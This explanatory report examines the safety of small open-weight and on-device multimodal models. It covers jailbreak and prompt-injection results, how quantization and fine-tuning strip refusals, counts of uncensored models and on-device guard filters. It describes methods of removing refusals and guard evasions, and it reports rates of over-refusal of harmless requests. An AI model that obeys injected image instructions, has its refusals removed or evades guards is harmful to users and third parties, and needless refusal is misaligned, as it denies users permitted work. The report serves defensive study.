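Microsoft's model page describes its safety tests, and the technical report gives the numerical results. For typed text, Microsoft had GPT-4o play a hostile user and counted the replies that contained violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content.

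| Test | Phi-4-multimodal | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to typed text | 4% | Llama 3.2 3B: 5% |
| Harmful replies when the text includes known jailbreaks | 2.25% | Llama 3.2 3B: 8%; Qwen2.5 3B: 14% |
| Harmful replies to speech | 3.25% | GPT-4o: 1% |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 92% | Llama 3.2 3B: 92.5% |
| Refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful | 26.4% | Llama 3.2 3B: 15.6% |
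| Image safety, three tests scored out of 10 (higher is safer) | 7.96, 6.39, 8.91 | Phi-3.5-Vision: 8.16, 5.44, 9.10 |

These rates are much lower than those from independent researchers, and the choice of test explains some of the difference. Microsoft's four categories are among the easier ones. Shi and colleagues found that models resisted requests for hateful and sexual content comparatively well and failed most on physical harm, malware and illegal activity. Microsoft also used known jailbreaks. With these, it measured a rate of 7.5% for its older Phi-3.5-mini, while Yi and colleagues measured 20% and 30% for the same model with stronger methods.

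Known jailbreaks lowered Phi-4-multimodal's rate of harmful replies from 4% to 2.25%. Microsoft's explanation, which is plausible, is that the model seems to detect them and becomes more careful, but that wouldn't help against an unfamiliar jailbreak. The model's caution also leads it to refuse about a quarter of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

The image results are scores and can't be compared with attack success rates. On two of the three tests, the new model scored slightly lower than Phi-3.5-Vision. Microsoft's red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses, concentrated on audio, which was new to the Phi family. It found that the model gave in more easily to persuasion, mostly in French and Italian, and to manipulation of the context. When another test asked the model to guess personal traits from a voice, such as the speaker's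 country of origin, it did so in 27% of cases. A system message, a standing instruction from the app developer, cut that to 0.4%, but only apps whose developers include the message have that protection.

Google DeepMind publishes less about Gemma 4. Its model page claims minimal violations, but the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives no rates. The claim covers text and image inputs but not audio, which the two smallest models also accept. Mitra's results support the claim that Gemma 4 refuses more than Gemma 3, at least for the largest version. They also suggest a gap, since misinformation attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Gemma 4 and misinformation isn't among the five examples of harmful content that Google DeepMind's page says its policies aim to prevent.

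The smallest Gemma 4 model, E2B, has under 3 billion parameters only by Google DeepMind's "effective" count of 2.3 billion. None of the independent tests described here included it, so users have only Google DeepMind's own claims about how well it refuses harmful requests.

### What compression does to refusals

Makers and researchers usually test a model at full precision and with all its layers. A phone app may run something smaller.

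An image encoder processes a picture in layers, and an app can save time and battery power by skipping the last ones and passing the unfinished result to the language model. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, found in *Layer-wise Alignment* (2024) that this weakens refusals. Safety training had taught the language model to respond to output from one particular layer, so output from other layers was unfamiliar to it. The problem appeared in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision. According to ScienceBlog's *UCR Team Teaches Slimmed AI To Refuse Harmful Prompts*, the middle layers were the most troublesome. The models still answered fluently with layers skipped, so a developer who checked only answer quality would miss the problem.

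Their repair repeats the safety training using the output of the encoder layer where the app will stop. Across three datasets, it reduced attack success rates by up to 48% and toxic language scores by up to 33.64%, though the typical reduction was smaller. The repaired models kept their accuracy on ordinary picture questions and still answered harmless questions that sounded suspicious. Only developers who trim a released model's encoder need this repair.

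Quantization affects far more people, because nearly everyone who runs a model on a phone uses a compressed copy. Its effect on refusals is less predictable. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on language models in which refusals got worse after quantization while benchmark scores stayed stable. A likely reason is that refusals depend on a small, fragile part of the network. A rounding method that aims for a low overall error can achieve it and still damage that part.

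According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), quantization usually weakens safety, but it has sometimes made a model refuse more, and moderate 4-bit compression has sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness. Users therefore can't assume that every 4-bit file loses the same amount of safety. One study summarised in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) found weaknesses that appeared only after 4-bit quantization. A different study found that compressed models could recover up to 83% of the sensitive information that earlier training had removed.

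Researchers have proposed repairs at different stages:

- Q-resafe patches a model after compression. It needs extra safety examples and works with only some kinds of quantization.
- The method in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* makes keeping refusals one of the goals of the rounding itself.
- *Q-realign* (2026) uses the compression step to restore refusals that a model lost when somebody retrained it for a special task. It adjusts the rounding in each layer so that the model can again tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

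These repairs are for whoever compresses the model. A home user who downloads a finished 4-bit file can't tell from its name whether anyone checked its refusals. A developer can compare the compressed file with the original on a public set such as XSTest, which contains both harmful questions and harmless ones that sound harmful. Both kinds are needed because a file that refuses everything would pass a test made only of harmful questions.

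### Pictures that give the model instructions

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get an answer the model is meant to refuse, while a prompt injection is an attack on the user, who unknowingly gives the model a picture or document containing a stranger's instruction. Spoken instructions in a recording could work the same way.

Refusal training is a poor defence against hostile images because the instructions in them don't have to be harmful in themselves. Sending a file to an email address is a normal request that becomes an attack only when the wrong person makes it. A model trained to recognise dangerous topics has no basis for refusing it.

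The damage depends on what the app lets the model do:

| What the model may do | What a successful injection can cause |
|---|---|
| Show text to the user | A false summary, or advice to visit a harmful website |
| Read private files, but not send anything | A misleading answer that uses private details |
| Read private files and use the network | Private data sent to a stranger |
| Run commands or change files | Deleted files or installed malware |

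Current small models have the abilities that the lower rows require. Google DeepMind says Gemma 4 can understand screens and call functions, which is how a model operates other programs. Microsoft says Phi-4-multimodal can read text from images and call tools.

Attack success rates from jailbreak tests can't be used as estimates of prompt injection rates. Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude prompt injection. Shi, Azulay and Wu, with their colleagues, measured whether models give harmful answers, not whether they obey a stranger's text in a picture. None of the tests described here gives an injection rate for a small model. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from Shi and colleagues' test, in which harmful content drawn as words got a harmful reply 35% of the time on average, compared with 21% for pictures without words. Small models therefore clearly read such words and use them,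 but the user's question in that test pointed to the picture's content, so the test differs from an injection.

Low image resolution may accidentally protect some small models, because they may be unable to read instructions in small print. A developer who raises the resolution so the model can read receipts also makes hidden instructions readable.

Developers can measure how often the model in their own app obeys instructions in images by adding a harmless one, such as to end the answer with a particular word, to 100 typical pictures. If the model never obeys, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who reached 1,000 users with the same picture would succeed with around 30 of them, so a good result on this test isn't enough reason to let the model delete files or send messages without asking.

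## What changes when anyone can alter the weights and nobody can recall them?

People can cheaply remove the refusals from a small open-weight model while keeping most of its abilities, and its maker cannot reverse the change or recall the copies. Researchers have made tampering harder, mainly by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, but no safeguard they tested has held up against every kind of tampering. The added danger depends on the type of harm, since a phone-sized model has little specialist knowledge and some harmful tasks, such as writing scam messages, need hardly any.

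### Why refusals come off so easily

A model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, and later safety training leaves that knowledge in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that later training usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities.

Someone who has the weights can train the model further on examples of compliance, which makes refusals unlikely again. They can also edit the weights directly to suppress a recognisable pattern that appears in the model's internal signals when it is about to refuse. This stops most refusals without new training. Both methods are cheap because neither has to teach the model new subject matter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that tampering may take only minutes and cost tens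 of dollars, even for a model that resists thousands of steps of retraining.

The broadest test so far, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), covers 21 text models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers altered each model in nine ways and searched for the settings that did the most damage. They scored its replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for replies that comply and are specific and convincing. They counted only alterations that lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. For every model, at least one such alteration gave a harm score above 0.74. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without special defences reached 0.86 to 0.90.

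The limit on lost ability matters because crude tampering can ruin a model. Without the limit, the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%, and a model that weak would also give a criminal poor help. Some of the final scores also overstate the effect of tampering. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before tampering, and some of the 21 models were base models, which are released without the training that turns a model into an assistant.

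### Harmless retraining can weaken refusals too

Retraining a model can weaken its refusals even when nobody intends it to. Makers invite customers to retrain small models on their own data, as Liquid AI does with LFM3. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B only on school maths problems reduced their safety substantially, though less than training on harmful examples did.

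The effect of harmless training on safety varies between models. In *DataShield* (2026), training on a general set of instructions and answers severely damaged the safety of Qwen2.5 but caused no obvious drop in Llama 3. Hossain and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harm score of 0.35 after harmless training, compared with 0.85 after hostile training. They looked for the most damaging settings, so an ordinary developer would usually do less harm.

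Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) found the same problem in audio models in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*. They retrained three open models on ordinary spoken questions, then played them harmful requests in synthesized speech. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers.

| Model | Before retraining | After random harmless recordings | After the harmless recordings most similar to harmful ones |
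|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 4.6% | 2.9–32.7% | 58.1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9–24.6% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 0.2% | 5.2–12.3% | 30.1% |

The random recordings are closest to what a developer would use, and their effect was inconsistent. Kimi-Audio refused slightly more after training on half of them and much less after training on three quarters. Its worst result, 87.1%, came from harmless recordings the researchers picked because their words were closest in meaning to harmful requests. Nobody would assemble such a set by accident, but a developer's own recordings could resemble it.

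The retraining left the part of the model that processes sound unchanged. The models still recognised harmful requests internally but had stopped refusing them. A written safety instruction in the system message cut the rate of compliance to nearly zero, and so did training only on the recordings least like harmful ones. These remedies work for honest developers but don't stop someone who wants to remove the refusals. Developers should also repeat any refusal tests after retraining, because the maker's results no longer apply.

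### How common are uncensored versions?

People who share models that don't refuse requests usually call them "uncensored". 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 of them published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. About 41% of these models and copies had 3 to 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and home graphics cards. Uploaders published about 89 new models a month until November 2025, when a free tool reduced the work of making one to a single command. The rate then rose to about 338 a month.

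An earlier count, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, or about 1.7%. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, but a few popular ones raise that average, as even the tenth most downloaded had 2.6 million. Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of the uncensored models as not suitable for all audiences.

Both counts are approximate because 10a Labs used a language model to sort the repositories and did not check its accuracy against human judgement. Models labelled "uncensored" don't always comply with unsafe requests. 10a Labs cite a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with 74.1% of them. Some files with the label also carry malware, as the poisoned GGUF models of November 2026 did.

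10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend uncensored models. It classed 411 of them (25%) as openly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or similar purposes. The rest could serve good or bad ends, and the largest group was general chatbots. The programs averaged about seven "stars" (users' bookmarks) each, so many probably have few users. The figures don't measure how many victims there are.

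### Attempts to make safeguards last

One defence is for the developer to repeatedly simulate an attacker retraining the model during safety training, and to adjust the weights so that the simulated attempt fails. Hossain and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct defended with this method, called TAR. It lowered the worst harm score from 0.88 to 0.76, but the defended model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the ordinary one. Another defence, CRL, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful requests. It preserved the model's ability but lowered the worst harm score by just 0.01.

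Defences did better against a weaker attack. When the attacker was limited to 64 training steps and only 2% of the examples were harmful, a tuned version of a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every tuned defence left a score of at least 0.82. Such training may therefore protect against a few bad examples in an honest developer's data, but not against someone determined to remove the model's refusals.

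These defences are weak partly because of what their designers assumed. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) points out that defences such as TAR expect an attacker to retrain the model, but direct editing needs no retraining. Unlearning, which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, has also proved weak. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that it tends to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and that researchers have broken leading methods by retraining models on as few as ten unrelated examples.

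Filtering the training data works better than adding safeguards afterwards because the model never learns the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strongest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents, without reducing general ability. They then tried to restore the knowledge with 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added afterwards. Training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid a rival safeguard but had no effect on the filtered models.

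That attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards. If each card rents for $3 an hour, it would cost around $100, so a well-funded group could try far more.

Two later experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their models, of up to 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on medical exams but lost almost nothing elsewhere, apart from a slight drop in biology. Restoring the medical knowledge to the largest model took 13 times as much retraining as restoring it after unlearning. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined data filtering with training the model against medical text during pretraining. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much retraining to regain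 the knowledge as a model that had only had its data filtered.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous information out of pretraining data, but their models could still use it when someone put it in the prompt, so an agent with web search could recover much of what the filter removed. Adding another safeguard blocked this, but no combination withstood retraining and supplied text together. Filtering works best for topics that depend on specialist facts. A developer can remove virology papers, but removing the ordinary persuasive writing that scams rely on would make the model worse at everything. Only the developer can filter, and only before pretraining, so filtering can't protect models already on people's laptops. The experiments all used text models, and nobody has shown that filtering text is enough when a model also learns from labelled pictures and diagrams.

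### How much danger does a small altered model add?

People who favour open release argue that a criminal can learn little from a small model that a web search wouldn't provide. They also point to privacy, independence from large companies, and the faults outside researchers find when they can examine the weights. Critics answer that small models are improving quickly, that one person can run them at great scale, and that nobody monitors local use.

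Several results support the claim that small models contain little knowledge. LFM3-1.7B answered only 7% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, and 7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* covers text models from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and finds that the dangerous ability released by removing safeguards grows with model size.

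OpenAI ran the most direct experiment before it released gpt-oss, its much larger open models of 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model remained weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and added at most slightly to what other open models could do in biology. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests another open model already scored at or near the same level. This is good evidence about one release in August 2025, but it compares gpt-oss with other models and doesn't measure how much any of them help a person who otherwise has only a search engine.

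The search-engine claim is weaker for reasoning than for facts. LFM3-1.7B scored 63% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions written to be hard to answer by searching the web. Each has four options, so a model that knew the answers to a share k of the questions and guessed the rest would score

k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

A score of 63% corresponds to a k of about 51%. That is high for a 1 GB model, although answering exam questions is very different from carrying out laboratory work. Search also makes up for some of a small model's missing knowledge. With tools, LFM3-1.7B's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 7% to 14%.

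Small models are also getting better at acting on their own. Liquid AI reports that LFM3-1.7B fixed 43% of the software problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, while its larger predecessor, with 2.6 billion parameters, fixed 18%. Arguments that rely on small models being weak therefore have to be checked again with each generation.

The UK AI Security Institute found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts the gap at six to ten months at the start of 2025. This shows that advanced abilities reach open weights within months. But these open models are very large and need server hardware, so the finding doesn't show how soon those abilities will reach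 a model that fits on a phone or laptop.

Fraud, spam and harassment need large quantities of fluent text, so a model's specialist knowledge is the wrong measure of its risk for these uses. Small models already produce such text, and a local model has no usage limits and no company watching for patterns. Removing the refusals may add less risk than it seems to. Many unmodified small models already answer harmful requests that come with a picture or a simple disguise, so an uncensored copy mostly saves the user some effort.

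Developers seldom publish the evidence that would settle the dispute. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* says developers measure safety privately, against standards they set themselves, and calls for testing how easily refusals can be removed before a model is openly released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says gpt-oss is the only leading open model whose developer reported results of adversarial fine-tuning before release.

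On present evidence, releasing one more phone-sized model adds little danger in biology or chemistry, because it contains few facts and thousands of uncensored alternatives already exist. But developers can make the same argument for every new release, while the abilities of available models keep rising. They could filter dangerous topics out of the training data and still preserve the privacy and independence that local models offer.

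### What a maker can't do after release

Faults in weights are harder to correct than faults in software.

| | Hosted model | Software library | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies a fix | The company, for everyone at once | Each user, by updating | Each user, by replacing the model |
| What happens to old copies | The company can switch them off | They keep working, but tools can flag the old version | They keep working and are hard to identify once altered |
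| Who can see misuse | The company, in its logs | Usually nobody | Nobody, unless the app keeps logs |

Software updates spread slowly, as the kernel flaw in Transformers showed, but most users want them because a flaw like that endangers their own machines. Refusals mainly protect other people, so someone who has removed them from a model has no reason to install a version that restores them.

Fixing software may take only a few changed lines, but to fix a model, its maker has to retrain it and publish new weights. Other people then have to compress the new version, and anyone who specialised the old one has to repeat that work. The uncensored models that 10a Labs counted had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, often under other people's accounts, and deleting the original does not remove them. Hugging Face no longer hosts one account that had published 936 compressed copies, but 10a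 Labs report that further copies remain elsewhere.

Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, so a hub could slow distribution by acting on a few accounts. Doing so would also disrupt legitimate users, since one of the three hosts more than 26,000 models, of which only a small share are uncensored.

Identifying an altered copy is difficult too. Changing a single weight changes the file's checksum, so a list of known files won't catch new variants. Developers can hide a watermark in the weights, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* warns that people can get around it with some effort. The institute suggests that developers stop offering a faulty model for download and release a safer replacement, which slows the spread and gives honest users a reason to switch. Developers have stronger options before release, such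 as filtering the data, letting outside auditors retrain the model, or giving access in stages while monitoring its use.

### Who has legal duties?

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation, give information to developers who build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Open models are exempt from the first two duties if the weights are public and the licence lets people use, change and share them, but the other two still apply. The duties to test for serious risks and reduce them apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

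Whether a small model counts depends on its training. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, and Liquid AI pretrained LFM3-1.7B on 22 trillion tokens, so

6 × 1.7 billion × 22 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²³ operations

| Legal threshold | Operations | LFM3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model, in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines | 10²³ | About twice the threshold |
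| Presumed systemic risk, in the EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | About 45 times below |
| Frontier model, in California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | About 450 times below |

By this estimate, Liquid AI must meet the basic EU duties for LFM3 but not the safety-testing ones. The company may not qualify for the open-source exemption, because the Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict commercial use, and LFM3's licence restricts it for larger companies.

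People who alter a model rarely take on its provider's duties. Under the guidelines, they normally do so only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. For LFM3-1.7B, that threshold is about 7.5 × 10²² operations, which would take a home graphics card running at 10¹⁴ operations a second 24 years. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Someone who exceeded the threshold with a model of this size would have to complete documentation and copyright paperwork, but Article 53 does not require a model to refuse harmful requests.

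The Act regulates finished products separately. A developer who builds a small model into a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, is responsible for it whatever the model's licence. The Act's bans on certain uses also cover open-source systems. The Act places no user duties on people who use a model for purely personal purposes, but fraud and harassment remain crimes whatever tool they use.

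California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, but it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also targets large frontier developers. A company such as Google can therefore have duties for its largest models but none under these laws for a phone-sized one. The laws are even further from covering someone who removes the small model's refusals at home.

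## Which safeguards for a model's inputs and answers can run on the device?

A filter that runs on the device can protect people who want protection, but anyone who controls the device can switch it off. Phones can already run a small text filter that adds about a seventh of a second to each request. Filters that process images are far larger, and many don't fit in a phone's memory beside the main model. For a model that takes actions, limits on which files and tools it can use are more dependable than any filter tested so far.

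### Who controls the device

Suppose a museum offers an app in which a small model answers questions about photographs of the exhibits. Visitors use the app unmodified, so its filter checks every input and answer. A visitor who wants instructions for making a weapon can avoid the filter by installing another app with an uncensored model.

Whether a filter can restrain a device's user depends more on who controls the device than on who owns it. A filter can restrain a child using a tablet or an employee using a work phone if the parent or employer blocks the installation of other apps. On their own laptops, people can remove a filter as easily as they can download a model without refusals.

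*LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) blurs the distinction between protecting users from harmful answers and stopping users who want them. Its phone filter is meant for a scenario in which someone downloads a model with weakened refusals, notices that it answers anything, and gradually starts to misuse it. The filter is a separate part of the chat app and can be turned off in the test app, so it wouldn't stop that person for long. It would help someone who doesn't know that the model is weakened and doesn't want harmful answers.

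### How a guard model works

A guard model is a separate classifier that checks a model's inputs or outputs. Most are language models that their makers have retrained to judge content instead of chatting. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a guard with 3 billion parameters that reads text and images. The app gives it some content and a question, such as whether the content promotes violence. The guard computes a raw score y for the answer "yes" and n for "no", and converts them into a probability:

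probability of "yes" = eʸ ÷ (eʸ + eⁿ)

If y is 2.0 and n is 0.5, the probability is e^2.0 ÷ (e^2.0 + e^0.5) = 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 1.65) = 0.82. The app blocks anything above a threshold, normally 0.5, so it would block this item. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would let the item through. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

Shieldstral is quick because it answers with a single token. Guards that write out their reasoning before answering take much longer. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 792 milliseconds for one such guard with 8 billion parameters, and 57 milliseconds for a version that doesn't write out its reasoning.

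An app can check requests before they reach the main model, check the model's answers, or do both. *SafeShield* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) tested both checks with a 4-billion-parameter text model on 400 harmful requests. Together, the checks cut the share of requests that got a harmful answer from 15.75% to 0.25%. Removing the input check raised the share to 6.75%, but removing the output check left it unchanged. Input checks also save time, because a blocked request never reaches the main model. The average time per request fell from about 2.5 seconds to 0.3.

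That test favours input checks because the requests were openly harmful. An output check is more useful when a harmless-looking question about a picture leads to a harmful answer, but the user sees nothing until the guard has checked the whole answer. A phone that produces 13 tokens a second needs about 15 seconds to generate a 200-token answer. Checking the answer in pieces shortens the wait, but the user may read the start of a harmful answer before the guard blocks the rest.

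### Guards that read images

Llama Guard 4, from Meta, has 12 billion parameters and judges a picture and its accompanying text together. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes it as able to run on a single graphics card, but suggests the older Llama Guard 3 1B, which reads only text, for edge devices. In Meta's in-house tests of answer checking, reproduced on NVIDIA's page for the model, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful answers in English and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. When the prompt included one image, it caught 41% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless ones.

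Guards trained mainly on conversations can do badly on pictures alone. *SingGuard* (2026) measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that were right. Llama Guard 4 scored below 0.7 in most categories. Its predecessor, Llama Guard 3 Vision, scored 0.0025 on pictures of weapons, catching almost none of them.

*ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes Google's 4-billion-parameter guard, which checks images for sexual, dangerous and violent content. On about 500 computer-generated images per category, it caught 90% to 92% of the harmful ones. Google's precision figures imply that it also flagged 8% to 10% of the harmless ones. On an outside set of 603 images, it wrongly flagged 11% as dangerous and 4% as violent. It isn't designed to follow a conversation or to judge how overlaid words change an image's meaning, so it could pass a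 harmless photograph with a harmful sentence printed across it.

Newer guards do better with fewer parameters. SingGuard's versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters all scored 0.90 to 0.91 on pictures alone. Shieldstral averaged 0.84 on three other picture tests, compared with 0.78 for the next best guard. Each guard's developers ran these comparisons, so the results probably favor their own model somewhat.

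Phi-4-multimodal accepts sound, but few guards do. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) presents one that covers text, images, video and audio, and *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) lists a version of it with 3 billion parameters. Transcribing speech and passing the words to a text guard takes less compute, but it loses tone and background sounds and adds transcription errors.

### Guards that researchers have run on phones

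Nakka and colleagues' filter, LiteLMGuard, has only 15 million parameters and reads only typed text. It took about 135 milliseconds on average when they ran it on a OnePlus 12, a Pixel 8 and a Samsung S21 from 2021. It recognised about 94% of harmful prompts, including two kinds of jailbreak. It misjudged no more than 3% of either harmful or harmless questions in a test set drawn from the same data as its training examples, but this is weak evidence of how often it would block real users.

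*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a different kind of guard, which checks what a phone agent is about to do. Before each tap or keystroke, the guard reads the user's request, the current screen and notes on the task so far. The researchers ran it on a device with a Snapdragon 8 Elite chip. The 2-billion-parameter version, compressed to 4 bits, blocked 71% of the actions the user hadn't authorised, but it also interrupted 14% of harmless tasks at least once. Extra training raised the share of unauthorised actions blocked to 76%, but the researchers didn't report phone measurements for that version.

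The guard took 4.7 seconds per action, so it would add about 42 seconds to a nine-step money transfer. A smaller version with 1.6 billion parameters took longer, at 5.6 seconds per action, and before compression it blocked only 59% of violations.

| Guard | Parameters | Reads | Harmful items caught | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | Text, images | 69% in English text, 41% with one image | 11%, 9% | 62 ms for text, not on a phone |
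| ShieldGemma 2 | 4 billion | Images | 90–92% | 8–10% | – |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | Text, images | F1 of 0.84 on images | – | – |
| SingGuard (smallest) | 2 billion | Text, images | F1 of 0.90 on images | – | – |
| MobileGrail, 4-bit | 2 billion | Screens and planned actions | 71% | 14% of harmless tasks | 4.7 s on a phone |
| LiteLMGuard | 15 million | Text | 94% | Up to 3% | 0.135 s on phones |
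| SafeShield | Several checks around a model | Text | 88% | 10.5% | 0.9 s for one harmless question, including the answer |

Each row comes from a different test, so the table can't be used to rank the guards. SafeShield's 88% is the combined result of its input and output checks. Without those checks, the main model blocked 69% through its own refusals.

### A memory budget for a phone

Suppose a phone lets an app use 4 GB, and the app runs Phi-4-multimodal. At 4 bits, the weights take up 2.8 GB. The model also has to store two tables, keys and values, for every token in the conversation. In Phi-4-multimodal, each token needs

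32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 tables × 2 bytes ≈ 0.13 MB

A 4,000-token conversation therefore takes about 0.5 GB. Allowing 0.4 GB for the runtime and image processing brings the total to 3.7 GB and leaves 0.3 GB for a guard. A single page photographed at high resolution, at about 12,300 tokens, would need 1.6 GB for these tables, which would put the total over budget even without a guard.

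The next table compares this with a much smaller main model, VisionPsy2-850M, which used 1.2 GB on a phone and would leave 2.8 GB. The table includes the smaller of two text guards from *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a 0.8-billion-parameter model meant for edge devices.

| Guard | Weights at 4 bits | Fits beside Phi-4-multimodal? | Fits beside VisionPsy2-850M? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLMGuard | 0.06 GB (at 32 bits) | Yes | Yes |
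| HaloGuard, 0.8 billion | 0.4 GB | No | Yes |
| SingGuard, 2 billion | 1 GB | No | Probably |
| Shieldstral | 1.5 GB | No | Probably |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 2 GB | No | Perhaps |
| Llama Guard 4 | 6 GB | No | No |

Guards need working memory too, so the size of their weights can greatly understate how much memory they use. MobileGrail's 2-billion-parameter guard has about 1 GB of weights at 4 bits, but its program occupied 3.9 GB. The 1.6-billion-parameter version occupied 1.2 GB. Switching from 8 bits to 4 reduced memory use by about 0.9 GB across the whole device but only 0.1 GB in the program's own total, so these figures may leave out some of the weights.

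When a guard doesn't fit in memory alongside the main model, the app can load the two in turn. If the phone reads 2 GB a second from storage, loading Shieldstral takes about 0.75 seconds and reloading Phi-4-multimodal takes 1.4. This delay may be acceptable for one photograph but not for a conversation.

The app can also reuse the main model's weights, either by asking the model to judge the request in a separate pass or by adding a small adapter trained for judging. *GuardReasoner-Omni* describes a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with a small built-in classifier for harmful images. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) compares the main model's predictions from the text alone, the image alone and both together, and treats an unusual mismatch as a sign of attack. All these methods save memory but share the main model's weaknesses. If someone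 has tampered with the main model, its judgement may be unreliable too, which is why Nakka and colleagues kept their filter separate.

A third option is to use the phone's text recognition to extract any words from the image and pass them to a small text filter. This should catch a harmful request written as plain text in the image, but not a harmful image without words.

### How guards fail

A text guard can't judge an image it doesn't receive. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave three guards the same 100 harmful requests, first typed and then drawn as images. WildGuard, a text-only guard, blocked all the typed requests and none of the drawn ones. Llama Guard 3 8B, also text-only, blocked 81 typed requests and no drawn ones. GuardReasoner-VL, which reads images, blocked 99 of each. With a main model that rarely refused, GuardReasoner-VL cut the success rate of image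 attacks from 60% to 2%, while the text guards left it at about 60%.

A system can look safe even when its guard misses harmful requests, because the main model refuses many by itself. In one comparison, a system with an image-reading guard refused all 100 requests drawn as images. A system with a text-only guard refused 91, but none of those refusals came from the guard. Developers can see how many refusals come from the guard by giving it a fixed refusal message and counting how often that message appears.

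Disguised text is harder for guards as well. When the same researchers encoded harmful requests as code or formal logic, WildGuard blocked 28% to 30% of them, compared with 98% when the test showed it the plain request. A guard in real use never has the plain request, so published results from tests that provide it can be far too optimistic.

Safeguards can also perform differently across languages. In Meta's tests, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful answers in English but only 43% in a multilingual set. It also wrongly flagged a smaller share of harmless answers in the multilingual set, 3% compared with 11% in English. Microsoft advises developers to use safeguards made for the languages their users speak.

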